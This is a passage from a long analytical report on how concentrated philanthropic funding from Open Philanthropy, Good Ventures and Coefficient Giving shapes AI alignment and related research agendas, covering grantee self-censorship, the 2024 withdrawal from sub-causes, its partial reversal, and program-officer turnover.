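Habryka described the problem most fully in 2024, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not embarrass it, say controversial things or annoy its allies, but would never ask for this directly. He said an organization that wasn't run by "the kind of person who gets the hint" would receive less and less money, or none. He was confident of the broad trend but warned that he was more likely to be wrong about this than about subjects where the evidence was easier to interpret.

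Habryka's own organization had lost most of its access to this money, and he has said in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that he considers Open Philanthropy's overall effect harmful. He was also the one who guessed that Redwood could no longer get funding, listed MIRI among the unfundable groups, and gave the secondhand account of pressure on FAR.AI, so those allegations don't independently support this one.

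In the podcast itself, Habryka added that the funder's own staff had to guess too. By his account, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

A second round of guessing makes the distortion worse. In the earlier example, suppose a program officer with no opinion of their own receives the grantee's report of 6, moves it halfway to the donor's 8, and passes on a 7. The donor then settles on 7.5, and the grantee's honest estimate makes up only an eighth of the result. Habryka predicted something similar in the forum thread with Muehlhauser. He expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a project's value to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong views about reputation,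 because Open Philanthropy's staff needed to stay in step with the donor.

The podcast's hosts described the episode as one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. One listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called reputation too narrow an explanation, and had also mentioned energy, attention, stress and political influence. This is a fair correction of Habryka's account of Moskovitz's motive, but it does little to reduce how much grantees have to guess, since they can probably predict what would embarrass a donor more easily than what would tire him.

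An anonymous policy worker gave a similar account in reply to Habryka's 2024 comment, describing pressure on people around the funder to "stay in line", including an expectation to check with others before saying or doing things. The worker had also seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers, apparently because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced. However, the worker disagreed with Habryka on several points, was comfortable with organizations "playing politics", and did not much mind that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding parts of his community.

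Blocking a project is direct pressure, so only the checking in is evidence of grantees conforming in advance. The policy worker named none of the blocked projects, so the claim can't be verified. However, the policy worker also conceded that the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm. Someone with only a grievance would have had less reason to admit either point.

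In 2024, after Good Ventures had announced that it would leave some areas, its donor, Moskovitz, accepted in a reply to Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended this and would try to mitigate it. He had nothing to gain by the admission, but he was writing about the people who worked at Open Philanthropy, and was relying on Habryka's reading of their feelings, which he trusted more than his own. The admission therefore gives some support to the idea that program officers had become cautious, but doesn't independently confirm that grantees had.

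The closest thing to a general report about grantees is Gooen's remark in 2025 that many people felt uncomfortable discussing their relationship with Open Philanthropy openly because of the imbalance of power. Gooen was replying to Moskovitz, who had written that it was hard to make the community accountable to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz said that the funder could withhold money only after the fact and with great damage to its reputation in the community, and that he could not stop people associated with the movement from doing things he disliked. Both may be right, because a donor can have little control over what people do and still make them careful about what they say to him.

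### Muehlhauser's reply

In a post on November 14, 2024, Muehlhauser disputed much of this account. He was defending his employer, but unlike its critics, he knew which proposals his team had received and what had happened to them.

He wrote that Open Philanthropy considered disagreement with its grantees normal. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including whether AI poses such risks at all. The policy groups it supported often argued for different measures, sometimes nearly opposite ones. He thought AI companies' safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticized the companies too rarely.

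Muehlhauser also argued that a proposal Good Ventures would not fund could still be worth sending. Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other donors interested in catastrophic risks, and in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. But those donors declined most of its recommendations, and he considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised.

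The discussion then turned to conservative groups working on AI policy. Muehlhauser had written that his team recommended such work to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, he confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but said that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, and he did not answer in the thread. A group deciding whether to apply still could not tell from the thread which kinds of advocacy Good Ventures would consider funding, which could easily make the group more cautious than the funder intended.

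Muehlhauser did not think this should affect what people did. His team had been looking for conservative policy projects for years and had found only a few that seemed good enough. Millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for more, so he thought the shortage was of good proposals. Habryka answered that Muehlhauser's team never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser asked him to send those people to the team's open call for proposals.

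Another participant, Michael Dickens, had asked for examples of grantees criticizing AI companies in their official communications. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted 32 links that a colleague had collected and called them a convenience sample. Six were posts by Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI. Habryka questioned some of the names, and two days later Muehlhauser acknowledged that two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, did not belong on the list because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Habryka had also questioned including a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but accepted that Open Philanthropy had funded the center in 2022.

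That leaves 30 links, enough to show that a grantee could criticize AI companies in public and keep its funding. Most were to individuals' posts on X, so they are weak evidence for the claim about official communications. They also can't show how many other grantees kept quiet. And the list did not address Habryka's more specific worry that an applicant could lose a grant by publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz. He had already written that Open Philanthropy was fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI, and he thought it was happy to work with its own critics, but he thought Good Ventures was much less tolerant.

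### Why a shortage of proposals fits both accounts

Muehlhauser's years of searching would produce few good proposals if few existed, but might also do so if people kept theirs to themselves. Suppose 40 people have ideas outside a funder's known tastes, and 8 of the ideas are good. If three quarters of these people stay silent, regardless of how good their ideas are, the funder receives 10 proposals, 2 of them good. The funder would receive the same number of proposals, and as many good ones, if only 10 people had such ideas, 2 of the ideas were good, and everyone applied.

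An active search is better evidence of scarcity than a low number of applications, because staff can approach people who would not have applied. But it works only if those people believe the interest is real and that an unsuccessful conversation won't count against them later. Habryka objected that the search had not reached those people.

A third possibility is that the funder lacks the staff to handle the proposals it could receive. A grantmaker who was setting up a new technical team at Open Philanthropy wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had limited its technical safety grants too much. The grantmaker added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. The grantmaker thus admits that the funder caused part of the problem, but the shortage of ready projects is again compatible with either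 account.

An experiment could tell them apart. The funder could randomly choose some of its grantees, invite them to submit proposals on a subject they might think unwelcome, and promise that a weak proposal would not affect their renewals. If everyone received this invitation and fully trusted it, it would bring in 30 more proposals, including 6 good ones, in the first imagined case and none in the second. Reviewers would have to score the proposals without knowing which applicants had been invited, because many weak proposals would support Muehlhauser's view.

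Existing records could also help. Many groups apply to more than one funder, and comparing their applications would show whether they send their less conventional ideas only to funders other than Coefficient. After a funder announces a new interest, ideas that people had been holding back should arrive within weeks, with plans and staff already in place, while ideas inspired by the announcement would take longer. Coefficient has the dates and subjects of the applications it receives, but outsiders would need its cooperation to analyze them.

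### Scientists who would change their work

Scientists in other fields have said that funding constraints shape their research. The founders of Fast Grants, a program set up in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly, later surveyed the scientists they had funded. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78 percent would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

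*COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) reports how 81 grant recipients said their research would change if their funding were permanent and unconstrained. They most often said they would make their projects more ambitious, work outside their usual field, or pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely or without merit.

The founders were criticizing the conventional grant system, and they surveyed people who had already sought money outside it, so the figure for scientists in general may be lower. The question was also hypothetical, and permanent funding would free scientists from other constraints besides a funder's opinions. It is also unclear whether the work they would rather do is better. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, told the same publication that public funders are cautious because they spend taxpayers' money and have little tolerance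 for failure.

In another survey, Myers and Tham asked researchers how they would use hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. They detected no effect of size or length on whether researchers chose riskier projects, and larger grants made researchers more inclined to expand their current work than to explore. Myers told Nature that funders would have to vary real grants to find out whether these answers hold in practice. If the answers do hold, giving a cautious grantee more money for longer may not be enough to make it propose something bolder. The two surveys are compatible if scientists are held back by how they expect funders to judge their work.

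Most of the Fast Grants scientists worked in the United States, where they could apply to several public and private funders. Their answers therefore suggest that scientists adjust their agendas to suit funders even when no single donor dominates. Some of the conformity in alignment research would presumably remain if its funding were less concentrated.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

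Malaria research in the 2000s is a closer parallel. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008), published in The New York Times, reported that total spending on this research had been as low as $84 million a year in the late 1990s. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation put about $1.2 billion into it from 2000 onward. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the effects of this funding in a memo to the WHO's director general, which the newspaper obtained.

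Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists had become "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. Each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and it was becoming hard to get an independent review of a research proposal. These scientists could conform simply by avoiding damage to colleagues whose success helped their own, without having to guess the funder's opinion as in Prendergast's model.

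His example was giving infants doses of an older malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Early studies had found about 25 percent fewer malaria cases, but each dose protected a child for only a month, the drug could occasionally cause fatal reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi said that when WHO raised doubts, the foundation and the scientists it funded responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

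Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health program, disagreed. He said the foundation did not second-guess or "hold captive" the scientists it backed, and that it encouraged a lot of external review. He did not know the details of the dispute over infants, but said researchers often differed about what their findings meant for policy. A WHO spokeswoman described the memo as the view of one department, and said the committees that set the agency's policies included scientists without Gates funding.

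Kochi had his own interests. His agency was losing authority as the foundation gained it, and he had lost an earlier post partly because he offended donors. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) also quotes a critic who accused him of rushing dubious figures on falling malaria deaths to the press. The accusation weakens his credibility as a defender of rigorous review, but it is irrelevant to whether the scientists were reviewing one another's work too gently.

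The foundation's grantees have also defended it. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to The Lancet, recipients of its major malaria awards disputed a separate analysis of its grants. They disclosed their awards and objected that the analysis left out organizations in developing countries that received the money through other grantees. Readers can check that specific objection whatever the writers' motives. General praise from them would have been much less useful, because both contented and frightened grantees would offer it.

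Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, told McNeil that Kochi was right and that the policy groups the foundation financed had fallen into "group think". He thought scientists were afraid of the foundation's head of malaria, Regina Rabinovich, whom he called autocratic, rather than of the foundation itself. Rabinovich declined to respond. Yamada called the description inaccurate and said she was entitled to her opinions. If Attaran was right, the scientists were trying to please one employee, and would have had to guess again at what the foundation wanted when someone else took her job.

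## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 and its partial return

Open Philanthropy's grantees had to revise their guesses in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" (narrow lines of work within its larger programs). These made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving, or less than about $29 million at its 2023 rate, and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It also would not enter new causes in the near term by default. All its main programs would continue, and it expected to keep increasing its giving through Open Philanthropy.

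Good Ventures said that adding too many areas in a couple of years had "stretched us too thin", because each one took up its leaders' time and energy. They wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees and assured them that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

The announcement made clear that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, confirmed this in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that Good Ventures had not deferred to his organization in weighing the pros and cons. He added that his staff would now set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' attention. Habryka suggested that the staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but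 thought it was a matter of judgment whether the change was huge. This is fairly good evidence that the staff favored some grants they could not recommend, since a chief executive gains little by admitting that his main donor turns away some of his staff's best ideas.

### Which areas closed

Neither organization published a list of the areas, according to the opening post of *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum thread from later in 2024. Outsiders had to piece together a list from remarks by the funder's staff and by groups that had lost funding.

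Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Macrostrategy is the study of large questions about humanity's long-term future. The rationalist community, which gathers around LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason. It included many of the first people to worry about AI risk.

| Area | Who confirmed that it was closed | Status in the October 2025 update |
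|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, June 2024 | Open to recommendations |
| Invertebrate welfare | Affected grantees; Moskovitz discussed insects as an example | Not named |
| Wild animal welfare | Affected grantees | Not named |
| Rationalist community building | Lightcone; Moskovitz in general terms | Not named |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser, November 2024 | Case by case |
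| Macrostrategy and futurism | Berger, when he announced its reopening | Case by case |

Berger said his staff had been interested in exploring digital minds, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter that area rather than leaving it. A forum participant also listed gene editing but was unsure what kind, and neither Berger nor Moskovitz confirmed it in the discussion.

People disagreed about how far the political restriction went. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center. Participants in the thread on lost funding gave counterexamples, including three immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and support in 2021 for a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union. These show that Open Philanthropy had been willing to work with the American right, but they had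 nothing to do with AI, and the 2021 support came well before the change. Muehlhauser's narrower statement, which covered only some kinds of advocacy, is the best evidence of the restriction's extent.

Some groups lost money in the same period for other reasons. Open Philanthropy stopped funding community-building aimed at high-school students, for example. It also handed responsibility for supporting effective altruism student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff member who announced the handover wrote that it fit Good Ventures' wish to fund fewer, less demanding areas, but that Good Ventures had not made the decision.

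The same announcement ended stipends for undergraduates who organize AI safety groups, though Open Philanthropy would still pay the groups' expenses. One consideration was that students presenting unconventional ideas should not also have to defend being paid to do so. Staff were therefore considering how AI safety grants would look to others, even though Good Ventures had not asked them to cut those grants. A student organizer could easily have mistaken the loss of stipends for part of Good Ventures' withdrawal.

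### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions at length in the June discussion. He was defending his own decision, but nobody apart from Tuna was better placed to explain it.

He wrote that his energy, attention, political influence and capacity for stress were more limited than his money. He had not foreseen this while Good Ventures was expanding, and had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much". He was willing to accept some strain, such as anxiety about retribution for the couple's work in national politics. He was less willing to accept it for insect welfare, because after long thought he was still not convinced that it should take priority over chickens, cows and pigs. The sums were small but kept growing, as did the number of similar areas, and he preferred to leave these areas to a donor who felt strongly about them.

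Moskovitz also felt responsible for what he paid for. He did not want to find out that someone he loathed had been speaking from a platform he had funded. He had first tried more selective cuts, but he could not reliably tell when a grant was made whether he would later object to the results. He added that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either.

Moskovitz thought that putting an intermediary between himself and the grantees would not have solved this. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker whose choices he would not control, but his team told him that critics would blame him anyway. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.

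Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that might hurt their reputation or was "weird" in a way that caused them other problems. Moskovitz called this "basically right", which encouraged the view that he was mainly worried about his reputation. He withdrew his agreement when readers took it to be about reputation alone.

His worry about digital minds was partly strategic. He thought such research would encourage the idea, as in the *Terminator* films, that AI becomes dangerous by becoming conscious, even though it could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He did not dispute that the subject mattered morally, and he hoped another donor would pay for the work and explain it.

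Other participants doubted that the cuts would help. One observed that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned work Good Ventures would keep funding, such as AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the criticism would continue but thought that doing less would attract less of it. Another participant pointed out that new donors might be less careful than Good Ventures, so handing areas over to them could make the movement's reputation worse. Moskovitz replied that spreading the risks across funders sometimes reduces some of them. Neither objection applies to his argument about attention, because leaving an area would save him attention even if the public never noticed.

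These answers only partly support the assurance that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed the closed areas were valuable, at least in expectation. But he also described the cuts as falling on areas that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential", so his doubts about an area's merits counted against it. Those doubts seem to have mattered more for insects than for digital minds. An affected grantee had no reason to conclude that its work was bad, and better results might not have saved its funding.

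Good Ventures' dominance was part of the problem. Moskovitz felt that the field was gaining multiple donors when the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, began giving to the same causes, but that feeling ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Berger argued that more donors would make funding steadier because grantees would have other sources of income and Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on being "such a disproportionately large funder". If he is right, a field with one dominant donor is fragile partly because that donor receives most of the requests, complaints and blame, and may withdraw as a result.

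### Closed areas or excluded organizations

Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures had described the change as leaving certain areas when he thought it was really blacklisting people for their methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that if it had only left areas, Lightcone could still have received money for its AI safety work. He based this on an email he had received and on what he had heard informally.

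Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying, which Habryka said he had not intended. Moskovitz explained that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to cut back the areas that were causing trouble, because he could not know every grantee. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it did more good than harm. Habryka thanked him for clarifying this. Both men therefore agreed that, for this community, the exclusion was based on more than the subject of each grant.

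Lightcone's grants show the change. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. So in 2023 Open Philanthropy could drop some of an organization's projects and keep funding others. By late 2024, according to Lightcone's fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone also claims in the appeal that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong very much worth funding. Lightcone had an incentive to say this because it was asking for donations, but the claim is consistent with the large grant those staff had recommended a year earlier.

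The 2023 grant also shows that Open Philanthropy had started to pull back from Lightcone before Good Ventures' announcement. Habryka recalled that in 2023, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it would support none of his projects except LessWrong.

Habryka later extended the claim to several other groups, including SPARC and ESPR, which run summer programs for talented teenagers. He wrote that multiple Open Philanthropy staff, whom he did not name, had confirmed to him that a group doing any work in a closed area generally could not get funding, except occasionally when that work was only a small part of what it did. Rethink Priorities, which researches both open and closed subjects, gave a milder account in the thread on lost funding. It described losing money for its work in the closed areas but did not mention a ban on the whole organization. This suggests the rule may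 not have applied everywhere, though a group hoping for future grants might not have wanted to discuss a ban.

The difference matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to pursue a side project. Suppose a laboratory gets $9 million of its $10 million annual budget from Good Ventures and spends $500,000 of that money on digital minds. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Good Ventures will stop funding that area. If only the project would lose its funding, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the laboratory would lose all its Good Ventures funding, the expected loss is $900,000 a year, which is more than the project costs. In the second case, the laboratory has a strong reason to drop the project or move it to a separate organization, even if its researchers think the work is excellent.

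### Who replaced the money

Lightcone shrank from spending about $8 million a year to about $3 million, but Good Ventures was only one cause. Much of the change happened in 2023. The FTX founders' Future Fund no longer existed, and Lightcone had to return around half of the money it had received from that fund. Lightcone also expected to get only half of any future grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because its donor, Jaan Tallinn, had helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. Two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each in 2023, and Lightcone has since relied mainly on private donors.

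The best-documented cases are in animal welfare rather than alignment, but they show how much notice grantees had and how long the replacement money would last. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, was getting about half its budget from Open Philanthropy. Its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024) reports that the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, had made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program could no longer fund.

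Good Ventures let the existing grants in these cases run to their end dates. New York University's program on wild animals had funding until August 2025, 14 months after the announcement. The grant to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which got 80 to 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, lasted until the end of 2025, and Wild Animal Initiative's lasted until June 2026. The Navigation Fund's commitment therefore added about a year and a half of funding for the university program, a year for the shrimp group and six months for Wild Animal Initiative.

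For Wild Animal Initiative, those six months were worth about $1 million, enough to fund three months of work at its current spending level, or five months if it cut its budget by 40 percent. It expected to keep most or all of its staff and cut grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 percent. It thought the Navigation Fund would probably renew its support for 2027 but probably not for 2028, and it aimed to manage without either funder by the end of 2027. It kept its research agenda but planned to do less of that research.

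Rethink Priorities had a commitment from the Navigation Fund for its insect work through 2026, but some of its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It also believed it had lost significant funding for research on digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative. The work continued, and for 2026 Rethink Priorities planned a core budget of $7.5 million, with new projects including an AI Cognition Initiative and a fund for neglected animals. It asked donors above all for unrestricted money, which it could move to whichever area had lost support. One of its staff wrote that in stronger years it had put close to $500,000 of this money into animal welfare.

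Scientists studying insect sentience did less well. Supporters set up the Arthropoda Foundation to help pay for research that Open Philanthropy had been funding, but in late 2024 it had not yet replaced all the lost money. Groups that closed or quietly changed subject would be less likely to answer a forum thread, so the public accounts probably make the recovery look better than it was.

While Good Ventures stayed out of digital minds, other donors moved in, roughly as it had said it hoped they would. In May 2025 *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium hosted by Longview Philanthropy, with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, that offered research fellowships, help for people changing careers, and grants for applied work.

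Habryka and Moskovitz had disagreed about how such cuts would affect other donors. Habryka believed that such unusual work had drawn donors such as McCaleb, Buterin and Tallinn to the field, and that cutting it would reduce their support. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive, and had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures' giving expanded. McCaleb's foundation then paid for much of the work that Good Ventures had dropped. Habryka seems to have been right that this work appeals to these donors, but at least one of them gave more after the cuts. The animal groups had mostly exchanged one large funder for another, and the new one had promised its money for a shorter time.

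### The October 2025 update

On October 1, 2025, Berger reported that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. He hoped to share clearer boundaries later. He gave no reason for the change. He did not think it was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly able to send such proposals to other donors.

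The reopening was partial. Berger did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community, and in its next fundraising appeal, for 2026, Lightcone still described most large funders as unable to support it. Funding for right-of-center policy also remained restricted, and that autumn Coefficient was still looking for other donors to fund some conservative groups.

It is unclear how much Good Ventures has since spent in the reopened areas. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year in the field, describes it only as a funder that "appears now open" to such work. The next large call for proposals came from another funder, Longview Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, invited work on the possible consciousness and legal position of AI systems and on how society might respond. A researcher in this area could therefore apply for funding in 2026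 without knowing Good Ventures' position on it.

### What an alignment laboratory could infer

The announcement gave most alignment laboratories no reason to change their agendas, because the withdrawal did not reflect a loss of interest in alignment. Moskovitz wrote in the same discussion that AI safety deserved more of his and Tuna's limited attention, and Coefficient's grants for technical safety more than tripled in 2025.

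An alignment organization could reasonably conclude that a program officer's support was no longer enough. Before the change, a group that had convinced Open Philanthropy's staff could be almost sure of the money. Afterward, it also had to consider whether the two donors behind Good Ventures would accept responsibility for the work, and it had no published list of excluded areas to consult. Studying the donors' past grants would not have helped much, because Good Ventures had funded much of the work it was now dropping.

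The renewal model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this uncertainty could matter. Take its first example, in which the new agenda is better, but suppose the funder would renew either agenda with probability 0.7 unless it first closed the new agenda's whole area. A laboratory that gets 90 percent of its income from this funder will keep the worse agenda if it thinks the chance of closure is above about 15 percent. If the funder provides 30 percent of its income, the laboratory will keep the worse agenda only if it thinks the chance is above about 63 percent.

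Good Ventures cut less than 5 percent of its giving, so for an ordinary technical agenda, such as testing models for deception, a 15 percent chance of closure would have been too pessimistic. The risk was higher for agendas related to the areas it left, including some in alignment research. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that people might be able to make deals with misaligned AI systems, paying them to reveal their misalignment or to help prevent other systems from taking over. Researchers would first have to find out what preferences AI systems have, if any, and the participant described this work as strongly connected to research on digital minds. A laboratory that depended heavily on Good Ventures would have had good reason to avoid that agenda in 2024, even if it thought the idea was promising.

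That closure lasted about 16 months, which is shorter than many grants. A laboratory with a new two-year grant could have waited until the area reopened, but one whose grant ended in early 2025 would have had to find another funder or lay off staff. Neither laboratory could have known in 2024 that the area would reopen. Since October 2025, such laboratories have had less reason to guess what Good Ventures would fund, because Berger asked to hear about promising work even if it did not fit Good Ventures.

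## What changes when the funder's staff and leaders change

The 2024 withdrawal came from the two donors behind Good Ventures. A laboratory's prospects can also change when one of the funder's employees leaves, even if the donors' views stay the same.

### Why one program officer counts for so much

A program officer's colleagues approve renewals, and they know the laboratory mainly from the officer's written case for the grant. Officers also influence how much a grantee asks for. Coefficient Giving credits particular staff with encouraging two grantees to make bigger plans. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended the $70 million for Redwood. Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what the funder had given Epoch in the previous four years.

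Much of what an officer knows is private. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, the head of one of Coefficient's AI teams listed access to private information about grantees as an advantage of working there. A reader who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that the fund hires people for only a month or two to do this, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same. The author answered that specific information made some of that fund's choices look worse, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made them. The author was recruiting grantmakers and so had a reason to stress the value of experience, but a group still can't rebut information it doesn't know an officer has.

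A grantee that loses its officer's support has few other funders to turn to. According to the same post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient was expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year, while the whole Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025. Another officer at Coefficient might support the grantee, but for a time Ajeya Cotra was its only senior grantmaker in technical safety. Habryka claimed in 2024 that the Alignment Research Center was not getting money from Open Philanthropy because of conflicts of interest between Cotra and the center's founder, Paul Christiano. Habryka was a critic and had no part in the decision, but if he was right, a second senior officer could have solved the problem.

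### What happens at a handover

A new officer inherits a grantee's file but not the years of conversation behind it, so they will reasonably rate the grantee closer to average. Suppose a laboratory's work deserves 8 out of 10, the average applicant deserves 5, and the funder renews anything rated above 6.5. An officer who has followed the laboratory for years gives 80 percent of the weight to what they have seen of it and 20 percent to the average, and rates it 7.4. A successor who gives 40 percent of the weight to the file and 60 percent to the average rates it 6.2 and turns it down, even though neither the research nor the funder's standards have changed. A new officer can also improve decisions, because they have no pride invested in the first grant and may end one that the old officer would have kept going out of loyalty.

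Staff have little time for this reassessment. The May 2026 post mentioned grantees already in the queue for renewal or expansion that nobody could investigate soon. The author's team had also closed an open call for proposals so staff could spend more time creating new organizations. Tham's study of delayed NIH grants found that a late renewal can seriously harm a laboratory with no other income.

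New officers also have their own interests. Cotra had researched when very powerful AI might arrive, and according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra* she ran a $25 million program on benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. That was about half of Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending for 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) examined the public grant database that October and found that 68 percent of the year's $28 million in technical grants had gone to evaluations and benchmarking. An officer with other interests might have chosen differently, but governments and AI companies were using some of these benchmarks, so there was a good case for funding them whoever was in charge.

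Coefficient has since hired people from particular parts of the field. Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. MacDermott came from LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott*. A grantee can benefit greatly from a change of officer. MacDermott had been in the job for well under a year when Coefficient announced its largest recommendation yet for Redwood.

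Some of the knowledge a funder loses when staff leave stays in the field. Nick Beckstead, who managed some of Open Philanthropy's grants on machine learning and AI safety, later ran the FTX founders' Future Fund, as he recounts in *About Me*. Grantees he thought well of then had a second funder that knew their work, until FTX collapsed. In 2026 a member of Coefficient's AI governance team left for Astralis. But many former officers go into research, where they can recommend a lab but not fund it. Cotra now works on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

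Turnover also makes it less worthwhile to please the current officer. Take the first example from the renewal model, in which the new agenda is better, the funder prefers the old one, and the laboratory gets 90 percent of its income from that funder. Suppose that if the officer leaves before the renewal, the successor will renew either agenda with probability 0.7. The laboratory then does better to pivot if it thinks the chance of a handover is above about 71 percent. In the reversed case, where the old agenda is better but the officer has lost interest in it, the laboratory does better to keep it if that chance is above about 58 percent.

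Those thresholds are high, but it has not been unusual for a grant portfolio to change hands during a three-year grant. Cotra began making grants in November 2022 and gave up the portfolio about two years later.

### Who has led the AI work

The dates below come mostly from the funder's own announcements. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it, alone or with Berger, until 2023.

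| Year | Led technical safety grants | Oversaw AI grantmaking | Technical safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Daniel Dewey, program officer for AI risk | Karnofsky | No comparable figure |
| 2021 | Dewey had left by May | Karnofsky, as co-chief executive | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | Ajeya Cotra, from November | Karnofsky | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | Cotra | Karnofsky, then Berger as sole chief executive from July | No comparable figure |
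| 2024 | Cotra, then Peter Favaloro from late in the year | Howie Lempel, on an interim basis, from about February | $46 million |
| 2025 | Favaloro | Emily Oehlsen, from March | $157 million |
| 2026 | Favaloro | Oehlsen | No separate figure |

Karnofsky's departure was more gradual than it looks in the records. *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* explains that he kept AI when he and Berger divided the organization in 2021. He later took a leave of absence and then became director of AI strategy, a change announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). When he left in April 2024, remaining on the board for the time being, he was no longer significantly involved in grantmaking. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that he was leaving partly to end confusion about whether he still was, especially since he was married to the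 president of a major AI company. Grantees had therefore lost him as a decision-maker well before he left.

His successors had less settled positions. Lempel had led Open Philanthropy's first work on catastrophic risks in 2014 and then run two of its major grantees, but in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, Berger described the appointment as a trial for both sides. The announcement also named an interim lead for the team that funds training and recruitment. By March 2025, Lempel was no longer on the leadership team. Organizations seeking renewal in 2024 often dealt with people who did not know whether they would still be in charge a year later.

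Critics noticed that the funder had few technical grantmakers. Around 2024, one participant in an online discussion counted only two technical safety grantmakers on its website, and Gooen suggested there might be just one working full-time. Favaloro conceded the shortage and blamed it partly on the difficulty of hiring technical grantmakers. The first hires for a new team to work alongside Cotra were junior.

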